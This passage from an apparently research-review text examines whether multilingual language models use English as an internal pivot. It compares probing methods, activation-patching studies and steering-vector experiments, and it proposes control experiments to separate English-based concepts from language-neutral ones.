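Suppose that, in one dimension, the English cloud is centred at 0 and the French cloud at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A state at 1.5 is closer to English, and the English density there is e², or about 7, times the French density, so English gets a share of 88%. With many dimensions, the ratios multiply. Fifty dimensions that each favour English by only 1.1 to 1 give a combined ratio of 117 to 1. If some of those dimensions carry the same information, the probe counts it repeatedly, so its shares can look more certain than they should.

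This probe avoids the problems of split words, start-token sets and synonyms, but it can miss a pivot through English. Suppose a model converts French text into something close to English in its middle layers. Researchers would label these English-like states French because they came from French texts. If the states differ consistently from ordinary English states, for example because they also encode that the answer must be in French, the probe can tell the two apart. It then correctly classifies the source text as French but does not detect the conversion to English. A low English share is therefore poor evidence against a pivot.

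The clouds may also reflect script or tokenization instead of language. A state in the first layer contains little more than the identity of the current token, which is often enough to reveal the language. The similar curves across exam subjects make topic an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out script or tokenization.

The data would allow a direct test of whether the probe is detecting script, because it includes languages with related scripts or origins. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in speech but have different scripts, while Hindi and Marathi share a script. If the probe confuses Hindi with Marathi more often than with Urdu, it is probably detecting the script.

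### Three probes on the same questions

Bayazit and colleagues evaluated up to 12 models and 27 languages. On the non-English exam questions, the mixture model gave English a smaller share than the raw lens did. Like the tuned lens, it favoured the language of the question.

The gap between the raw lens and the mixture model was widest in the third quarter of the layers, especially for models of medium multilingual ability. In Llama-3.1, the raw lens still showed a strong English signal in layers where the mixture model already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both methods gave English little probability, so the choice of probe has less effect on that model's average English share.

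The tuned lens and the mixture model can both hide an English detour, so their agreement is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the tuned lens on web text balanced across all 27 languages, so only about one twenty-seventh of the text was English, which may have shifted the lens's readings away from English. They list the fitting corpus among the choices that could shift absolute values, but expect the general trends to hold. The Cambridge results make it worth repeating the comparison with a tuned lens fitted mostly on English.

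The mixture model did find some English. In Aya-23, the share of questions on which English ranked first rose noticeably for part of the layers and then fell again. In Llama-2, the pivots were a mixture of English and other languages. Neither result can come from English words having their own tokens, because the probe never decodes a word. Bayazit and colleagues had also fitted the probe to states from text in the question's language, so that language would have been a better match if the states had kept their usual form. These pivots are therefore some of the more interesting evidence for English, but they are not proof, because the clouds were fitted on ordinary sentences and exam questions may contain formulas or Latin abbreviations that shift the states.

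The mixture model also detected changes much earlier in the network than the decoded continuations, which generally changed only in later layers. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the leading language's share dropped sharply near the start and recovered in the middle and late layers. In Apertus it stayed low until it rose late in the network, and in OLMo-2 it was high almost throughout. A study that reports the layer where an English phase begins should therefore also name the probe it used.

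### Disagreement during training

Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B through training, at ten matching points between about 210 billion and 4 trillion tokens. The two models developed differently:

- In OLMo-2, the mixture model separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint on. The leading language in decoded text became clear only over the first 20 to 30% of training. Confident pivots were rare with the mixture model. With decoding they were moderately common and slowly increased.
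- In Apertus, both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of training. After that, the leading language had an average share of about 0.9 in the late layers.

Throughout training, the mixture model and the decoding probe seldom chose the same leading language for either language model, and they agreed least often for Apertus. The baseline for judging an agreement rate is about 5%, which is how often two probes would agree if they guessed independently and evenly among the 21 candidate languages.

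The low agreement between the probes in Apertus is striking because each probe's top language had a high share in the late layers. If the top languages differ there too, either at least one probe is often wrong despite the high share, or the two probes measure different things. Bayazit and colleagues favour the second explanation. A state may resemble other states from French text and still be easiest to decode as English. In either case, a share of 0.9 does not guarantee that a probe has identified the language the model is using.

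### Testing a probe on a known detour

Bayazit and colleagues cannot decide which probe is right because they have no independent record to check against. Their main models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes might disagree less or more at other sizes.

Researchers could calibrate the probes on a model trained to encode English in a middle layer. They would train two small multilingual models on the same text, but also train one to predict the English translation of the next word from that layer. A useful probe should find more English there in the model with the extra task. The task would need its own output matrix, because training the middle layer through the ordinary unembedding matrix would favour the logit lens. If a probe can't distinguish the two models, its failure to find English in another model would be poor evidence against an English pivot there. If a probe also finds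 strong English in a third model, trained to predict Chinese translations instead, its English readings are probably an artifact.

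## Testing an English pivot by intervening on hidden states

A lens or probe can detect English in a hidden state even if the model never uses it. The component that raises the score of "flower" may be a by-product of training on mostly English text, and the model might answer 花 just as well without it. To test whether the component matters, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

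Qian and Scherrer found a case in which a hidden state contains information that has almost no effect there. They compared Gemma 3's states just before it wrote in one of two closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. At layers 24 and 25, 50 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into simpler components, captured over 90% of the average difference between the two languages. Yet replacing the whole state with one from the other language switched the output language in only 6 to 7% of cases, compared with 0 to 3% without replacement. The model probably chooses between such languages using information at other token positions.

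### Swapping hidden states between two prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts, a donor and a recipient. At one layer and token position, the donor's hidden state replaces the recipient's:

hⱼ(recipient) ← hⱼ(donor)

The later layers then run as usual on the altered state. They can still attend to the recipient's other token positions, which the patch does not change. If the answer changes, the copied state contained something that the later layers use.

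*Separating Tongue from Thought* applied this method to Llama-2-7B with 200 pairs of translation prompts. In the paper's example, the donor asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the recipient asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

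| Patched layer | Most likely answer | Language comes from | Concept comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Recipient | Recipient |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | Donor | Recipient |
| From about 16 | libro ("book" in Italian) | Donor | Donor |

The middle row is the most informative. By layer 12, the hidden state at the final position already contains the instruction to answer in Italian, so the patch transfers that instruction. The state does not yet contain the concept, so the later layers get the concept from the French word in the recipient prompt and produce the Italian for "lemon". From about layer 16, the state contains both the instruction and the concept.

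The lack of change before layer 12 could mean that the final position holds no information yet, or that the donor and recipient hold the same information there. Dumas and colleagues tested this with donor prompts that had no solvable task. Donors with the same format but random words and languages still had no effect up to layer 11, so the state contains nothing specific to the translation by then. But when the donor was only a label and a quotation mark, with no examples, performance fell from layer 4 onward. The early state therefore seems to mark where an answer belongs, and the two original prompts share that marker.

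The order was similar in other models, but the stage in which only the language changes was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that these models determine the language and the concept closer to the same time. They mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order, so the sequence may depend on the task.

None of the three stages produces English, but this is not evidence against an English pivot. If the state at layer 20 represented the English word "book" plus an instruction to answer in Italian, the later layers would translate the word and still output "libro". The experiment shows that language and concept can vary separately, but it doesn't show whether the concept has an English form.

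### Averaging a concept over several languages

Dumas and colleagues then asked whether a concept is tied to the language of the word that expressed it. If it isn't, the state for a concept in language i has roughly two parts:

zᵢ = c + ℓᵢ

Here c is the concept and ℓᵢ is the language. If the model represents them separately, averaging over several languages leaves c unchanged and blends only the language parts. If they are entangled, the average should be a confusing mixture that the model translates badly.

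Here they patched the last token of the word to be translated rather than the final quotation mark, replacing its state at a chosen layer and all later ones with the average of the donors' states. The donors had input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the recipient again translated from French into Chinese. Llama-2-7B gave the donors' concept a high probability in Chinese when patching began at any layer from 0 to 15, and the average worked better than a state from a single German–Italian prompt. Averaging also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B.

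Averaging can improve an estimate simply by removing noise, so Dumas and colleagues also averaged over five sets of examples while keeping the German–Italian pair fixed. This brought no improvement. They suggest that averaging over languages works like a majority vote, because the model may recognise a concept well in some languages and poorly in others. It could also resolve ambiguity, since the German "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock" but the Dutch "kasteel" means only "castle".

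The choice of donors is flawed because Chinese is both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so one of the averaged states comes from the answer word itself. The German–Italian control contains no Chinese, so it can't rule out that this state caused the improvement. Repeating the test without the Chinese donor would show whether it did.

Another experiment partly answers this objection. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition, and the model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word directly. They used a separate language model to measure how similar the definitions were to dictionary definitions, so the result does not depend on the first token of a word. For English and French definitions, the donors contained no words in the language of the definition.

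These results are good evidence against concepts tied to the input language, but they fit an English pivot as well as they fit language-neutral concepts. If Llama-2 converts the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" into the same English-like state, that state is the shared part c, and averaging preserves it just as it would preserve a language-neutral concept. Dumas and colleagues compared language-neutral concepts with concepts tied to the input language, and their test doesn't exclude a third possibility, that the concepts are English-based.

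### A switch to English before the content arrives

Qian and Scherrer used whole sentences instead of single words and looked for English directly. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and poorly in another. The donor state came from the good direction and the recipient was the poor one, both at the last token of the prompt, just before the translation begins. They compared four kinds of donor:

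- A matched donor translates the same sentence as the recipient.
- A shuffled donor translates a different sentence.
- A mean donor is the average of all the donor states, rescaled to their typical length.
- A mean-difference donor adds the average difference between good and poor directions to the recipient's own state.

Only the matched donor contains the content of the recipient's sentence. If all four have the same effect, content can't be the cause.

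In the main experiment, on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with 34 layers, the donors translated into English and the recipients into other languages. Patching did little before layer 15, but between layers 15 and 16 the outputs became much more like the English reference translations. On chrF++, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference, the improvement over the unpatched output rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with matched donors and from 7.8 to 28.5 with shuffled ones. The mean and mean-difference donors had similar effects. Across the six pairs of translation directions, 68 to 94% of outputs were in English.

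Content became transferable one layer later. To test content transfer, Qian and Scherrer used pairs in which both directions had the same target language, so no language switch was possible. Matched donors were only 0.43 points better than shuffled ones at layer 16, but 4.43 points better at layer 17. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with matched donors also jumped, from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with shuffled donors stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

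The specific target language took effect later still when it wasn't English, usually between layers 22 and 24. Two other models showed the same order:

| | Gemma 3 (4B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama-3.1 the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, so its first two stages are less distinct.

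The last row is the least certain. It comes from two pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Gemma, at most 12% of outputs switched at any layer for the first pair (about 18 of 148) and 8% for the second (about 12 of 151). The logit lens gives some independent support for layer 24. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a total probability of 0.05 to 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

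### Donors that do not translate into English

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default English signal. But all the donor states in the main experiment came from prompts that asked for English. The states could contain that instruction, which would also explain the English output.

A default shared by every prompt could not produce this result by itself. The recipient's state would contain it too, so replacing that state with the donor's would not change it, and the mean-difference donor would cancel it out. The donors must therefore differ from the recipients in some way. They may contain an instruction to write English. Alternatively, the model may have a default in the usual sense, falling back on English because the donors lack a signal to write another language.

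Donors with other target languages could help test whether the model defaults to English. If a donor whose target language is Chinese made a Khmer prompt produce English at layer 16, that would be strong evidence of such a default. But Qian and Scherrer would have counted that output as "other", so their results cannot show whether it happened. Chinese donors switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and Hindi donors switched at most 42% to Hindi.

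One set of donors translated into German, and these also switched outputs early, between layers 15 and 17. The early signal may cover several common languages in Latin script. But the recipients were supposed to write Chinese, and for such pairs the researchers dated the switch by script, so an English output would count as a switch to German. They did identify most outputs as German at the layer with the strongest effect, but that layer may come later.

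The result also depends on the recipient. When the recipient was supposed to produce Kashmiri, which Gemma writes very badly, donors for other languages switched the output as early as layer 17. The fairest comparison would use the same Khmer prompts as recipients and vary only the donor language, using English, German, Chinese and Hindi. Adding a donor that names no language would directly test for a default to English, because if the output still turned English, no instruction in the donor could be responsible.

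The order Qian and Scherrer found also seems to conflict with that of Dumas and colleagues, who found that a specific language, Italian, took effect before the concept. The two studies used different models, prompts and donor languages. Italian is a common language in Latin script, like the German and English donors that worked early in Gemma. Repeating the Llama-2 experiment with a donor that outputs Chinese and a recipient that outputs Italian would show whether the early language switch depends on the choice of Italian.

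### Steering with vectors from English sentences

Schut and colleagues changed hidden states by adding something to them instead of replacing them. A steering vector is the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of sentences, for example sentences about love and sentences about hate. Researchers add it to the state while the model writes:

hⱼ ← hⱼ + γv

The number γ sets the strength. Adding the "love" vector should make the model more likely to write about love.

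Schut and colleagues computed such topic vectors from English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin sentences. They then used the vectors to steer four models toward a topic in each language, adding a second vector to encourage the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the output sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into repetition or nonsense. The English topic vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors computed from the output language.

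They argue that if the concept space is universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. They therefore dispute Dumas and colleagues' conclusion and argue that models choose content words in a space close to English. They also note that Wu and colleagues found English vectors comparable to, or slightly better than, target-language vectors, which suggests a smaller advantage for English.

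In a related test, the researchers mixed the hidden states of the same prompt in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch. Accuracy generally stayed between that of the two original prompts, so mixing did not destroy the fact. All four models were most likely to answer in English, which is evidence of a preference for English output. However, many capitals, including Ottawa, have the same name in English and Dutch, so the language of an answer is not always clear.

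### Why English vectors might work better

An English vector could be a more accurate estimate of a direction that all languages share. The topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Imagine that each is the same shared direction, with length 1, plus unrelated noise. If the squared length of the noise is 0.10 for English and 0.42 for French, their similarity is

1 ÷ √(1.10 × 1.42) = 0.80

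which matches the reported value. With both vectors scaled to the same length, the English one pushes the state about 14% further along the shared direction. It would steer better although the direction itself is neutral. Such a difference in noise is plausible because the models have seen far more English, and the English test words also split into fewer tokens.

*SteerEval* (2026) used steering to improve automatic scores for summaries in several languages. With Aya Expanse 8B, a vector averaged over languages always did better than the language's own vector. For Russian and Turkish, the language's own vector made the scores worse, while the average improved them. The suggested reason is that averaging suppresses noise specific to each language.

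Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, provide more direct evidence against inferring a model's internal language from which language supplies the best steering vectors. They steered four models toward metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm in six languages. On Qwen3-8B, vectors computed from Bengali raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for German vectors. This is poor grounds for concluding that Qwen thinks in Bengali. Steering Bengali text with vectors from other languages didn't work at all on this model, so a language can supply good vectors even when steering works poorly on text in that language.

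When the output was English, vectors from other languages also did slightly better than English vectors in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues then split each language's vector into a component along the average of the other languages' vectors and a remainder. The average direction worked at least as well as the language's own vector, and the remainder worked less well. This does not overturn the result of Schut and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues tested figures of speech rather than topics, but the same split would be a good control for it. If the advantage of English vectors comes from the average direction, they are probably just better estimates of that direction. If it comes from the remainder, English itself contributes something.

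The design of the steering experiment may also favour English in several ways:

- Schut and colleagues report results for the best layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. A comparison at fixed layers would show whether English leads throughout or only succeeds at more of them.
- They used a strength of 5 for topic vectors. If English vectors are longer, the same setting pushes harder. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats vector length and scaling as a possible explanation for its own multilingual advantage, and uses controlled experiments on Hausa to check.
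- The vector for the output language is the difference between that language and English. It can cancel leftover English in an English topic vector, but in a Dutch topic vector it adds to the Dutch already there and may overshoot.
- English shares 14 of the test words with Dutch and about 16 with French. If an English vector makes the model write "water", this counts as a success in Dutch.

The last problem doesn't affect Mandarin, so the Mandarin results are better evidence than the Dutch or French ones.

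Even a real advantage would not mean that the vectors carry English words. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) computed vectors for the relation "antonym" from English prompts and added them while the model worked on Spanish words. The model produced the Spanish antonym. A vector computed from English prompts can therefore represent a relation that the model expresses in whatever language the context requires.

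### What patching can miss

The results of activation patching still depend on how researchers score the output. In the experiments by Dumas and colleagues, a first token can belong to a word outside the test. Qian and Scherrer avoid this by examining whole translations, but they patch only before the first generated token, and a model that has started a sentence in English will probably finish it in English. The patch may therefore produce an output entirely in English by changing only the first word.

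The position of the patch matters as much as the layer. In the averaging test, replacing the state of the word to be translated worked only until about layer 15, because by then the concept had already reached the final position. A researcher who patched only that word at layer 20 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. Qian and Scherrer warn about this in their study, which changes a single position at a single layer. When a patch fails, the information may still be at another position or spread over several layers.

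Patching also creates combinations that do not occur in normal use, such as a state about a German word inside a French prompt. The model's response shows what a state can cause, which may differ from what that state does in an ordinary run. Steering adds to this problem because a strong vector can push the state far outside its usual range. Schut and colleagues checked the text for stuttering, but this check would miss unusual states that lead to fluent text.

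### English words, English-leaning concepts or neutral concepts

The results of all three studies are consistent with a model translating a foreign word into an English word and then into the target language, but they could also occur without the English step. Neither Dumas and colleagues nor Qian and Scherrer tested whether removing the English word for a concept makes the answer worse. The steering result is the closest to evidence for the English step, since English vectors changed what the models wrote in other languages. However, the English vectors could have had this effect because they were more accurate.

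Strictly neutral concepts have stronger support in one respect, because Dumas and colleagues showed in several models that a concept can be separated from the language of the word that expressed it. The definition experiment confirms this with longer outputs. But a concept that is independent of German or Russian could still be closer to some languages than to others. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also found that English behaves differently from other languages in patching experiments on Aya Expanse and Llama, where it neither influenced other languages nor responded to them in the usual way. The paper suggests that English may represent meaning more neutrally in these models, which would make a neutral concept hard to distinguish from an English one.

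The combined evidence best fits the view that concepts are shared between languages but lie closer to English. This would explain why averaging works and why the lens returns English words. It would also fit the early switch to English and the strong English steering vectors, although both have other possible explanations. The evidence that concepts are shared is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they lie closer to English, and the evidence that the model must go through English words is weak.

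Researchers could use English words with two meanings to distinguish between the last two possibilities. The French words "printemps" (the season) and "ressort" (a metal coil) are both "spring" in English, but 春天 and 弹簧 in Chinese. Researchers could isolate what the two English uses of "spring" have in common beyond being English, and add it to the middle layers while the model translates "ressort" into Chinese. This should make the wrong answer 春天 more likely if the later layers translate from the English word, but not if they work from the concept of a coil, even if that concept lies close to English.
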